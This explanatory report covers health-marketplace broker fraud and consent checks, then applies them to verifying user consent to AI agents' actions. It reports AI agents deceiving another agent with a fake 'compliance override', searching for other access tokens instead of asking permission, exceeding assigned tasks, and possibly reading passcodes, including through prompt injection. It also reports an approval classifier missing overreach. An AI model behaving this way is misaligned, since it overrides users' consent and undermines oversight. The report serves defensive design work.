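The call improved on the earlier methods because someone with no stake in the commission now heard from the consumer before the change took effect. But the call center confirmed the consumer's identity by checking three pieces of personal information, which a dishonest broker could find in the consumer's marketplace record and give to an accomplice posing as the consumer.

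CMS officials and five of the organizations GAO interviewed said people had posed as consumers on these calls. CMS reviews such cases individually and may refer them for investigation. GAO does not estimate how many impostors succeeded.

The requirement also did not cover many new enrollments. Bagdoyan told Congress that brokers could avoid the call by submitting a new application instead of changing an existing one. In October 2024, CMS extended the calls to new applications on EDE platforms that lacked a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document. A broker with someone's real Social Security number could still enroll that person without a call.

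Some platforms had let consumers approve a broker's request without the call center, by opening a link sent to their phone. CMS reportedly halted this method. A link alone shows only that someone with access to the phone opened it, so a broker who had entered his own number could approve the request himself. Links returned in October 2026, with an identity check for riskier applications.

### GAO's fictitious applicants

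GAO tested the marketplace's checks by applying for coverage under invented identities. Investigators created 20 identities and, in October 2024, submitted applications for four of them, two through HealthCare.gov and two by phone with brokers, who used EDE platforms.

The marketplace approved all four for fully subsidized coverage in November and December. The government paid insurers a total of about $2,350 a month for them.

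The two HealthCare.gov applicants failed the online identity check, as they should have. They then sent in fictitious identity documents, and the marketplace cleared them to apply.

The other two applicants had Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. The brokers' software flagged the numbers as unverified, so both brokers phoned the call center. During the calls, the applicants gave their brokers permission to continue without them, and the brokers did so, finishing the applications with the call center. CMS's guidelines already required an identity check for applicants on EDE platforms, but nobody asked either applicant for identity documents.

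The marketplace asked some applicants for evidence of income, citizenship or a Social Security number. GAO generally sent nothing, and the deadlines fell after the plan year ended. In one case, the marketplace wrote that it had confirmed an applicant's income from documents he had submitted, although GAO had not submitted any.

GAO then sought coverage for all 20 identities for 2025. The marketplace approved 19, and GAO dropped the other application after a broker stopped responding. The marketplace later canceled coverage for one of the 19 because GAO had not provided proof of citizenship. The remaining 18 still had coverage in September 2025, and their tax credits cost more than $10,000 a month.

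These tests are better evidence about identity checks than about consent checks. The investigators wanted the coverage, so the brokers had consent to enroll the applicants, even though the applicants were fictitious. But a system that can't verify that an applicant exists also can't verify that the applicant consented. In the two broker-assisted cases, once the applicant had given permission, the call center let the broker finish a new application without the applicant on the line.

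Twenty applications are too few to estimate how often false ones succeed, and GAO warns against generalizing from them. But its tests for 2014 through 2016 had similar results, so the weakness was not new. In July 2026, GAO said the investigation was still ongoing, and it does not seem to have published final results since.

### The October 2026 change

On May 27, 2026, CMS announced that EDE platforms would have to contact consumers directly before brokers could act for them. The platforms had until October 12 to comply. CMS's *EDE Change Request (CR) 109* (2026), a set of questions and answers published in August, explains the two checks involved.

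Identity proofing establishes that the consumer is who they claim to be. Authorization establishes that the consumer allows a specific broker to act for them. CMS requires authorization for every application or enrollment that a broker submits through an EDE platform, but it requires identity proofing only for those it considers high-risk. An application is high-risk if any of these is true:

- The consumer is new to the marketplace or is applying for coverage in a different state.
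- The consumer has an active health plan that costs them $30 a month or less after the tax credit.
- The consumer is working with a new or different broker.

The criteria match the known abuses fairly well. A dishonest broker trying to take another broker's client is new to that client, and people enrolled without their knowledge are less likely to notice a plan that costs them little or nothing.

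For a high-risk application, the process works like this:

1. The broker gets the consumer's consent and documents it, as before. This must happen before the broker searches for the consumer's record.
2. The platform contacts the consumer by text, email or automated phone call.
3. The consumer passes an identity check run by the credit bureau Experian or by another service that CMS has approved.
4. The consumer authorizes the broker, usually with a one-time passcode or a link.
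5. The platform lets the broker continue.

Each passcode or link works once and expires within 15 minutes. A platform may send at most three messages in 24 hours about the same broker and application, which should make it harder for a broker to pressure a consumer into consenting with repeated requests.

With these checks in place, CMS lifted the 2024 block that had sent brokers to the call center for changes such as plan switches. The call center also generally stopped accepting changes requested by brokers, though consumers can still call on their own.

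The new process is a better identity check than the phone calls, because knowing a name, address and birth date should no longer be enough to pass. It also shows the consumer the request without relying on the broker to pass it on. But it works only if the platform has the consumer's correct contact details.

For a returning customer, the platform sends the passcode to the phone number or email address on the existing application. GAO found some contact details in its 2024 data that seemed to belong to brokers. If a broker has already replaced a client's phone number with one he controls, the passcode goes to him. If the client also pays more than $30 a month and the broker is not new to her, CMS treats the application as low-risk, and he can authorize himself without an identity check.

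EDE platforms must limit how often the same contact details appear and restrict temporary phone numbers, according to *Agent authorization*, HealthSherpa's guide for brokers who use its EDE platform. A broker would therefore find it hard to pass off their own contact details or temporary numbers as those of hundreds of clients.

The identity check also has a weaker backup. Someone who fails it can phone Experian's help desk, try another approved service on some platforms, or apply through HealthCare.gov and upload identity documents for a worker to review. GAO's fictitious applicants got through HealthCare.gov with false documents in 2024, though this route is slower for a broker, who would have to open an account and prepare documents for each person.

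Identity proofing also doesn't establish whether a person understood what they were agreeing to, so it might not stop a scheme like Lloyd and Strong's, which paid real people to sign up.

### An authorized broker is not an authorized plan change

Marketplace's *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment* (2026), a public radio report, states that consumers now have to approve any enrollment or change. Under the narrower requirement described in CMS's August document, the consumer authorizes a broker, and the authorization lasts for the plan year unless the consumer authorizes someone else.

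HealthSherpa tells brokers that they need a client's consent once per plan year for each broker and platform. A broker who makes five changes for a client on one platform that year has to ask only once, but has to ask again to use a second platform.

Suppose Elena, in Texas, pays $20 a month for her plan. On November 5, her broker Mark sends her an authorization request for 2027. She proves her identity and approves the request. On a recorded call, she tells Mark to renew her current plan because it covers her cardiologist.

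On December 10, Mark moves Elena to a different insurer that pays him a higher commission. The platform checks whether Mark has an active authorization for 2027. He does, so the change goes through without another message to her. She may not find out until January, when she tries to see her cardiologist.

The authorization proves only that Elena let Mark into her application (access authorization). He also needed her consent to the plan he chose on December 10 (action consent). The best evidence of whether she gave it is Mark's own recording of the November call, which would show that he ignored her instructions. But he keeps the recording, and CMS will probably hear it only if Elena complains.

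A stranger would have needed his own authorization to make the same switch. Elena would have received a message about a broker she did not know and could have declined it. The new system should therefore be much better at stopping strangers than at supervising a broker the consumer has already approved.

CMS says that authorization does not replace consent. HealthSherpa warns brokers that an "Authorized" label beside a client's name does not mean the client has consented. A broker can request authorization and consent from a single client together, but HealthSherpa stores the answers separately.

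The timing also shows that authorization can't be consent to a particular plan. HealthSherpa lets brokers request 2027 authorizations from up to 1,000 clients at once before open enrollment, when the platform doesn't yet have 2027 plan data. A client who approves in October therefore can't know which plan the broker will select. Brokers also can't include a request for consent in these bulk requests.

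Clients may not realize how much they are approving. HealthSherpa lets brokers rewrite the email that asks for consent, and provides sample wording in which the broker wants to "make sure your information is up to date." A client could reasonably take that for a routine update. The sample does not mention that the broker will be able to submit enrollments for the rest of the plan year, although the linked page may explain more.

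Authorization can also affect who earns the commission, at least indirectly. Only one broker can hold an active authorization at a time, so if Elena asks a second broker, Ruth, for advice and approves Ruth's request, Mark loses his access. He remains broker of record for now, because authorization is tied to the broker's CMS username, while the insurer pays according to the producer number on the enrollment.

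Ruth can then resubmit Elena's existing enrollment with her own producer number and become broker of record. According to HealthSherpa, she can do this without changing the application, even outside open enrollment. Ruth still needs Elena's consent under federal rules, but the platform doesn't require a second passcode to confirm it.

### California, Georgia and New Mexico

State marketplaces were already using one-time passcodes when GAO compared three of them with the federal marketplace. The federal column below describes the system GAO audited, before the October 2026 change.

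| | Federal marketplace | California | Georgia | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of consent | Attestation, with a three-way call for some actions | Passcode or three-way call before a broker carries out enrollment work | Passcode before a new broker of record can take over and act | Passcode before a broker carries out enrollment work |
| Who can open an existing record | Any registered broker who attests to consent | Only the broker of record | A new broker of record, after a passcode | The broker of record, or another broker after a passcode |
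| Events that trigger a notice | None of those listed for the states | New enrollments, enrollment changes and changes of broker | Changes of broker | Record searches, new enrollments, enrollment changes and changes of broker |

California's marketplace accepts three-way calls, which impostors exploited in the federal marketplace. GAO points out that brokers in California can't search for a stranger's record, so it is harder for them to find the answers to the identity questions. A three-way call can therefore be better evidence of consent in California than in the federal marketplace.

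Georgia's passcode resembles the new federal authorization in that it confirms the consumer accepts a new broker, who can then act on the enrollment. California and New Mexico require a passcode (or, in California, a call) before a broker does enrollment work. That seems closer to consent to a specific action, but GAO does not say whether a broker needs a new passcode or call for every change. If one passcode covers a whole session, Elena would still have much the same problem.

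Marketplace reported that all 21 state-run marketplaces already require consumers' approval and have had much less fraud. That fits what state officials told GAO, but those officials may view their own systems favorably, and GAO examined only three states, as examples.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of passcodes, because all three states restrict access to records and notify consumers of at least some events. Either measure might prevent abuse without a passcode. GAO gives no complaint counts for the states.

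The states also differ in their customers. California and New Mexico have expanded Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the poverty level, so relatively few of their residents qualify for the free marketplace plans that dishonest brokers favored. Several large states on the federal marketplace, including Texas and Florida, have not expanded Medicaid. CMS officials told GAO that the state marketplaces' controls might explain their lower level of fraud, but differences in customers could also contribute.

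Brokers considered Georgia one of the worst states for plan switching in early 2024, when it still used the federal system. For 2025 it moved to its own marketplace, the first run by a state to let brokers use EDE platforms. Georgia has not fully expanded Medicaid, so its pool of low-income customers probably changed less than its controls did. Comparing complaints from before and after the move would test those controls better than comparing Georgia with California, but it would not separate the effect of the passcode from the effects of other changes Georgia made at the same time.

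### Delays and customers who are hard to reach

Many brokers wanted stronger checks. Ronnell Nolan, president of the brokers' group Health Agents for America, told Marketplace that she had warned CMS for years and that brokers had been "screaming for fraud changes." Brokers' complaints in late 2026 were partly about how the new checks worked.

On November 24, Bell (2026) reported in *Brokers urge CMS to extend HealthCare.gov open enrollment deadlines* that some brokers were seeing applicants struggle with identity proofing. Brokers wanted CMS to extend the deadlines, which were December 15 for coverage starting on January 1 and January 15 for the end of open enrollment. Their requests are evidence that some applicants had trouble, but don't show how many honest people failed the check or gave up. Brokers also had a financial reason to want more time, because they lose commissions when applications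 stall.

The limits that protect consumers can also cause delays. A client who is at work may not see a message before its link expires after 15 minutes. After three messages, the broker has to wait until the next day to send another. On December 15, the client could lose a month of coverage because of that wait.

CMS tells brokers to collect both a phone number and an email address that the new customer can use. This could exclude some of the people who most need help, such as homeless people without phones. Couples or relatives who share a phone or an email account may also have trouble, because limits on reusing contact details can stop a platform from sending the request. Those limits make it harder for a broker to put his own number on many applications, but a platform can't easily tell a shared family phone from a broker's phone.

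Returning customers who have changed their phone number can call the marketplace to update it, but the broker can't be on the line. They can also apply through HealthCare.gov or the consumer side of an EDE platform. HealthSherpa lets brokers send customers a link for changing their contact details. CMS permits texts, emails and automated phone calls. The calls might help people who have only a landline, but HealthSherpa's guide lists only texts and emails as options for brokers.

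Language can be another obstacle. Johnny Wallin, chief operating officer of a Texas insurance agency, told Marketplace that his staff work with people who speak Arabic, Vietnamese, Urdu and Pashto, among other languages. HealthSherpa offers authorization requests in English and Spanish. Brokers can rewrite the emails but not the texts, so a Vietnamese speaker who hired a broker to deal with messages she can't read might still get one by text, asking her to open a link within 15 minutes.

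## Verifying a user's consent to an AI agent's action

A bank or shop faces much the same problem as the marketplace when an AI agent reports that its user has approved a transfer or purchase. The table ranks the kinds of proof the bank or shop could accept, from easiest to hardest to produce without the user.

| Proof | Who holds the evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
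| The AI agent's word | Nobody | The agent reported an approval | The agent may be mistaken or hijacked |
| A chat transcript | The company running the agent | What the user typed | Someone must judge whether those words covered this act |
| A consent screen from when the user connected the account | The account service | The user let this agent in | It doesn't mention the act |
| An approval inside the AI product | The company running the agent | The user approved a request on that company's screen | The service has to trust the company |
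| An approval given directly to the service on the user's own device | The account service | Someone with the user's device approved the act shown | The user may approve without reading |

An AI agent's statement that the user consented is equivalent to a broker's attestation, and an agent's false statements can mislead other software as well as people. In an experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tried to get another's approval by deception, in one case by claiming to forward a "binding compliance override" that did not exist. The second agent approved in 40 to 44 percent of runs in which the first made a false claim, compared with 27 percent of the other runs. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, so the false claims may not explain the whole gap.

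A transcript is better, but it can be hard to interpret. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, an automated check approves or blocks the AI agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision the wrong way. In tests on 52 real cases of overreach, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change did not authorize overwriting the project's shared history. A bank reading a customer's chat would have the same difficulty, usually with less context.

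A consent screen is harder to fake, but a user who accepts one grants access without approving any particular action, as with the marketplace's yearly authorization. The user can approve a specific action inside the AI product, but the account service learns of that approval only through the company that runs the agent.

The service can avoid both problems by getting approval directly from the user, with a request that names the action and does not pass through the AI agent. Existing standards cover each of these requirements.

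### Requests that name the exact transaction

The scope of an ordinary access token might permit "payments" without saying how much or to whom. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, the standard also known as RFC 9396, add a way to request permission for one transaction. Their example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A." If an AI agent were making the payment, it would work like this:

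1. The agent's software sends the bank's authorization server a request that lists the type of transaction, the amount, the currency, and the recipient's name and account number.
2. The server checks the fields. It must refuse the request if it finds an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing one.
3. The server asks the user to consent to this payment.
4. If she agrees, the server issues a token with the payment details attached.
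5. The agent's software sends the token to the bank's payment system, which compares the details with the payment. A request to send €1,235 or to pay Merchant B should fail.

The request may pass through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. Software can prevent this by signing the request or sending it straight to the server. The bank decides how to display the details, so the standard can't guarantee that the user will understand them.

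Each service defines its own transaction types, so an AI agent may not know which fields to send to a bank or shop it hasn't used before. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, June 2026) would let software look up the fields and let the service report what is missing.

### Approval on a separate device

An approval screen that names the transaction does not help if the AI agent controls the browser it appears in, because the agent could click "agree" itself. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard, CIBA, that moves the approval to another device.

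1. The AI agent's software sends a request directly to the bank, identifying the user and often including a short message for her.
2. The bank immediately replies with a reference number and tries to reach the user.
3. The user sees the request on her own phone, confirms her identity, and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the software receives an access token for the request.

The message can be too short to show a user what she is approving. In an example from Curity's *Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Flow*, it is "2X56," a code that can help her match a request on her phone to one on her computer. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires a readable statement of purpose instead. CIBA requests can also carry the fields from RFC 9396, so the phone could show "Pay €123.50 to Merchant A."

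Someone who can send these requests could keep sending them until the user gives in. CMS's cap on authorization messages addresses the same risk in the marketplace.

### Signed mandates in Google's payments protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds proof that a merchant can check at the time of sale and that both sides can use in a later dispute. The proof is a "mandate," a digital document with a signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. A checkout mandate covers the items, and a payment mandate covers the amount and payment method. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase with the user present:

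1. The AI agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a list of its contents.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and sends them to an approval screen called a "trusted surface."
3. The user reviews the purchase and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The approval screen then signs the mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
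5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the cart, takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prohibits AI models from running the approval screen. It also requires the checks to run in ordinary code, so a persuasive message from the AI agent can't influence them.

A user who will be away can sign an "open" mandate in advance, such as one for two concert tickets costing no more than $1,000. The mandate contains the AI agent's public key so that other software can't use it, and it should expire as soon as the task allows. One sample in the documentation lasts an hour and permits the purchase of one pair of limited-edition sneakers from one merchant. Once the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant checks this against the user's conditions. If the merchant can't tell whether the purchase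 meets those conditions, it can require the user to return and approve it.

These checks would catch some of the mistakes AI agents make. If Matt Smith had signed an open mandate for his groceries that didn't mention eggs, the merchant should have rejected a cart with 72 eggs. But the AI agent drafts the mandate, so if it had already misread his list, the eggs would have been in the draft, and only Smith could have caught the error.

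How much a signature proves depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows the company that runs the AI agent to sign after the user approves in its app. The merchant then has evidence that the company reported an approval, which is weaker evidence than a signature made with the user's own key. The company's signature will be valid even if its approval process fails.

AP2 also protects only purchases that use it. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online shopping, a merchant that has agreed with an AI platform to use AP2 must refuse a checkout without a mandate. A commentary in Fortune suggests that bank transfers and releases of medical records could trigger a new confirmation.

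### A mandate for a change of health plan

AP2 covers purchases, but a marketplace could use the same structure for enrollments. Suppose Elena uses an AI agent instead of her broker Mark, and the agent proposes renewing her plan for 2027. The table shows the fields a mandate might need, with invented values.

| Field | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder and application | Elena, 2027 application | Someone using the approval on another record |
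| AI agent | Its identifier and public key | Another delegate using the approval |
| Action | Renew the current plan | A general approval covering later changes |
| Plan and insurer | The exact plan number | Unwanted plan switches |
| People covered and start date | Elena only, January 1, 2027 | Family members missing from the application |
| Income and tax credit | $24,000 a year, $430 a month | Invented incomes that lead to tax debts |
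| Premium and deductible | $20 a month, $1,500 a year | Unexpected costs |
| Broker of record | None | Redirected commissions |
| Contact details | No change | Notices going to someone else |
| Expiry and uses | 15 minutes, once | Reuse of an old approval |

With a mandate like this, Mark could not have switched Elena's plan in December using her November authorization. The marketplace would have needed a new approval from her that named the new insurer.

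Elena could also sign an open mandate that lets the agent renew her current plan if the premium stays below $40 a month and requires it to ask her otherwise. Code can check the plan number and price, but it could check that the plan covers her cardiologist only if the marketplace had a reliable list of each plan's doctors. The approval screen would therefore at least need to warn her about a change of insurer.

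### What current products ask users to confirm

AI companies ask for a user's approval most consistently when the agent is making a purchase. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI is offering first to US subscribers to its Pro plan, requires a Face ID check for each purchase and pays with a token, so the AI agent never sees the card number. The check is good evidence that the user consented to that one purchase, but the user still gives that approval inside OpenAI's product.

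ChatGPT's agent mode also asks before sending email, and OpenAI trains it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users can write "Custom Rules" about what a Dot, OpenAI's AI agent, may do on its own, and that a separate check runs before it acts. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes an early tester whose Dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once he approved.

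Anthropic is moving away from asking users to approve each action. In late October 2026, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way to do the task.

Some prompts give users very little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that ChatGPT Actions, a feature for connecting outside services, and the AI agent Manus asked "Allow this action?" by default with no context. The review dates from May, so these prompts may have changed.

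### How often people approve

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company earlier reported 93 percent. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the rate alone doesn't show that people are careless.

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent), including 137 of the 143 that testers refused.

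Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests that are almost always harmless.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone protecting her own bank account. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. The results are good evidence that people miss dangerous commands in routine coding work, but may apply less well to an occasional request to spend money.

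*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a study closer to consumer use. Participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The agent asked 34 of the participants to approve every action, and they approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task, or 40 percent.

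Participants did distinguish between requests. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Some may also have welcomed the extra help, and a user who knowingly approves a phone call has consented to it. The 40 percent may therefore include real consent as well as errors.

Participants in another group set their own rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They mostly chose "ask," which left the decision to them, and they then approved 67 percent of the oversteps they were asked about.

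### Better prompts

More informative prompts seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In its main example, a user allows an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send "report.csv," which contains the raw invoices.

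The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom saw one type of prompt and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
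| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further drop from stating the combined effect could be due to chance. With the best prompt, people took about twice as long to decide as with the short description, and they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in everyday use, where unsafe requests are much rarer and people have less reason to expect one.

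People may also not realize what they have missed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while overlooking hidden defects. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people deceived through compromised AI agents, suggests that once users delegate a task, they ask whether it is done instead of whether it is safe.

People do seem to pay attention to at least some prompts. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) almost always examined the AI agent's action when it explicitly asked them to, such as before placing an order. But examining an order doesn't guarantee spotting what is wrong with it.

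### Fewer approvals, and the limits of relying on them

These results support asking users for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some users who reject a plan may prefer another approach, but they are evidently reading the plans.

Excessive prompting can also make people turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

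Software can remove many less important questions. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a command can do, cut permission prompts by 84 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, and give a stronger warning or ask for a second confirmation when she can't. A consumer AI agent might search for flights without asking, but ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket.

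When users see fewer prompts, each answer matters more, so a mistake can do more harm. A user who approves a plan also hasn't seen how the AI agent will carry it out. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. An agent might also change a request after the user approves it, so Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if the details change.

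A recorded approval can also hurt the user later. AP2's mandates are meant to serve as evidence in disputes. If a customer signs a mandate for the wrong purchase without reading it, that mandate may be the best evidence against her refund claim.

Automated checks make mistakes too: auto mode's check missed 17 percent of real cases of overreach. Anthropic has since strengthened it, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers use. Approvals therefore work best in addition to limits that the account service enforces without asking anyone.

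### When the AI agent can read the passcode

A one-time passcode is supposed to show that the account holder approved something, but it only shows that someone could read her messages. Many people now give an AI agent that ability. Suppose Elena has connected one to her email:

1. The AI agent asks a shop to change the delivery address on her account.
2. The shop emails a passcode to Elena.
3. The AI agent finds the email and enters the code in its browser.
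4. The shop records that Elena approved the change.

An AI agent needs only read-only access to a user's email to find a verification code sent there. Dots already use read-only tools to read connected apps in the background, and each Dot has its own browser. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the agent find a code and pass it on.

AI agents have done similar things with other credentials. Anthropic describes one that hit a login error and searched files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. That happened in programming work, so it is only indirect evidence of how consumer AI agents handle passcodes. But an agent trained to finish tasks could easily enter the code as just another step.

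The same weakness affects the marketplace's new authorization requests, which can arrive by email. If Elena tells her AI agent to handle her messages, the agent might open a broker's link and approve the request. It might not pass the identity check for high-risk applications, but other requests may need only the link or a passcode.

Users can keep the AI agent out of the account that receives their passcodes, but this is inconvenient if they also use that account as their main email. AI companies could hide passcode messages from their agents, although they would have to recognize every service's message format. The account service usually can't tell which of a customer's inboxes an AI agent can read.

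A face or fingerprint check on the user's phone is harder for an AI agent to complete, especially if the agent runs in the cloud. Approval through CIBA, or an AP2 mandate signed on the phone, could include such a check. A plain "approve" button would give less protection if the agent can operate the phone. People without a suitable phone would need another method, and if that method is an emailed code, the agent may be able to read it.

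## Limits on what an authorized delegate may do

A user may approve a request without reading it, and an AI agent that can read her passcodes may approve it for her. The account service can avoid relying on her approval by refusing certain actions whatever the delegate says about consent. CMS set two such limits on brokers in 2024. Complaints about the conduct those limits blocked then fell sharply, while complaints about conduct that was still possible kept rising.

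### The two blocks of 2024

From July 19, 2024, a broker could no longer change a consumer's enrollment through a private website unless the broker was already on that enrollment. CMS later explained that the marketplace returned an error code for other attempts. A blocked broker could arrange a three-way call or ask the consumer to submit the change herself. CMS told brokers in a notice that a call center worker would typically go through the application questions and plan selection during the call. The consumer could authorize the broker for that call only or for up to a year.

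The block did not affect brokers already on an enrollment, regardless of how they got there. If a dishonest broker took over a client on July 10, the client's original broker probably needed a three-way call to get the client back. This is uncertain because CMS's announcement did not define what made a broker "associated" with a policy, as KFF Health News' *Biden Administration Tightens Broker Access to Healthcare.gov To Thwart Rogue Sign-Ups* pointed out.

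The block also did not cover new enrollments. An obvious way around it was to file a second application for someone who already had coverage, but CMS told brokers it would cancel such duplicates shortly after they appeared. A false application for an uninsured person would not look like a duplicate, however, because that person has no earlier enrollment. Jeff Wu, a CMS official, confirmed that first-time applicants did not need a three-way call, according to KFF Health News' *Anti-Fraud Efforts Meet Real-World Test During ACA Enrollment Period*.

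In October 2024, CMS began refusing new applications that brokers submitted through EDE platforms without a verifiable Social Security number or immigration document. When it announced the change, CMS (2024) mentioned only Social Security numbers, which brokers had to provide for every applicant except newborns. For most of the first two months of open enrollment, until a system update in late December, people without a number had to apply by phone or submit their own application online.

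| What a broker tried to do alone on an EDE platform | Result once both blocks were in place |
|---|---|
| Change the plan of a client whose enrollment already named the broker | Allowed |
| Change the plan of another broker's client, or take over the commission | Refused |
| File a second application for someone already enrolled | CMS said it would cancel the new enrollment |
| File a new application without a verifiable number or document | Refused |
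| File a new application for an uninsured person, using her real Social Security number | Allowed |

### The first results

Three months after the July block, CMS (2024) reported that changes to commission information on enrollments had fallen by nearly 90 percent, plan changes involving a broker by nearly 70 percent, and casework about unauthorized plan switches by about 30 percent.

The two larger figures count every change, including those that clients wanted. The number of changes would have fallen even if every broker had been honest, because the block made changes harder to make. CMS also gave the percentages without the underlying counts or the comparison period. Still, a drop of nearly 90 percent suggests that clients had not asked for many of the earlier commission changes and would not have confirmed them by phone.

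The 30 percent figure comes closer to measuring harm, but it probably lags behind the misconduct, because someone who complained in September might have lost her plan in May.

CMS also published running totals of complaints, which allow a rough check. It had received 73,884 complaints about switches and 134,368 about new enrollments by the end of June, and 90,863 and 183,553 by the end of August (CMS, 2024). The differences give 16,979 complaints about switches and 49,185 about new enrollments for July and August.

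| Complaints received per month, on average | January to June 2024 | July and August 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized plan switches | 12,314 | 8,490 | down 31% |
| Unauthorized enrollments | 22,395 | 24,593 | up 10% |

The two kinds of complaint therefore began to diverge within weeks of the block, which covered only one of them. However, two months is a short period, and the block was not yet in place for the first 18 days of July.

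### Whether the misconduct moved

The divergence was much larger by the end of 2025. GAO divides the confirmed complaints as follows. (Its table prints the 2024 enrollment figure as "170,88," with a digit missing. Subtracting the year's 87,544 switches from the 258,424 confirmed complaints counted earlier for 2024 gives 170,880.)

| Confirmed complaints | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized enrollments | 48,787 | 170,880 | 270,521 |
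| Unauthorized plan switches | 17,761 | 87,544 | 29,083 |
| Enrollments as a share of the total | 73% | 66% | 90% |

Between 2024 and 2025, confirmed unauthorized switches fell by 67 percent and confirmed unauthorized enrollments rose by 58 percent. Dishonest brokers who could no longer take other brokers' clients may have started enrolling uninsured people instead, which was still possible and paid the same commission.

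Some testimony supports this. In late 2024, Ronnell Nolan of Health Agents for America told KFF Health News that "rogue entities" were already finding workarounds. She spoke for brokers who wanted CMS to adopt passcodes instead, and the article gives no details of the workarounds. Some of the shift may also come from how complaints were classified. If a broker took over an insured client by filing a second application, CMS might have recorded the client's complaint as an unauthorized enrollment.

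But displacement can't easily account for the whole increase. Enrollment complaints rose by 99,641, while switch complaints fell by only 58,461. Even if every lost switch complaint had become an enrollment complaint, about 41,000 of the additional complaints would remain unexplained. Enrollment complaints had also grown 3.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, and most of that growth came before the July block.

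Late reporting probably explains part of the rise, since a complaint made in 2025 may concern coverage from 2024. People whose plans are switched often find out when they next see a doctor, but someone who doesn't know she is insured may not find out until tax season. Unauthorized enrollments surged in 2024, and many of the victims probably complained in 2025. The count for 2025 could therefore have risen even if brokers made no more false enrollments than in 2024.

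Wider awareness is a weaker explanation. CMS began warning consumers on social media in July 2024, and press coverage continued, which should have produced more complaints about both enrollments and switches. Publicity may have inflated the number of enrollment complaints, but it can't explain why they rose while complaints about switches fell by two-thirds.

Monthly complaints, sorted by the date of the disputed enrollment, would help separate these explanations, but GAO's report has only annual totals. There is strong evidence that the July block reduced switching, since three separate measures fell while the conduct it didn't block did not decline. Some misconduct probably did move to new enrollments, but the published figures can't show how much.

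The open route either stayed in use or had been heavily used before. In September 2026, CMS announced that it would cancel more than 760,000 people's enrollments as unauthorized, and it paused new broker registrations for 2027 (Hughes, 2026, *CMS freezes new ACA broker registrations for 2027, culls ‘unauthorized’ enrollees*).

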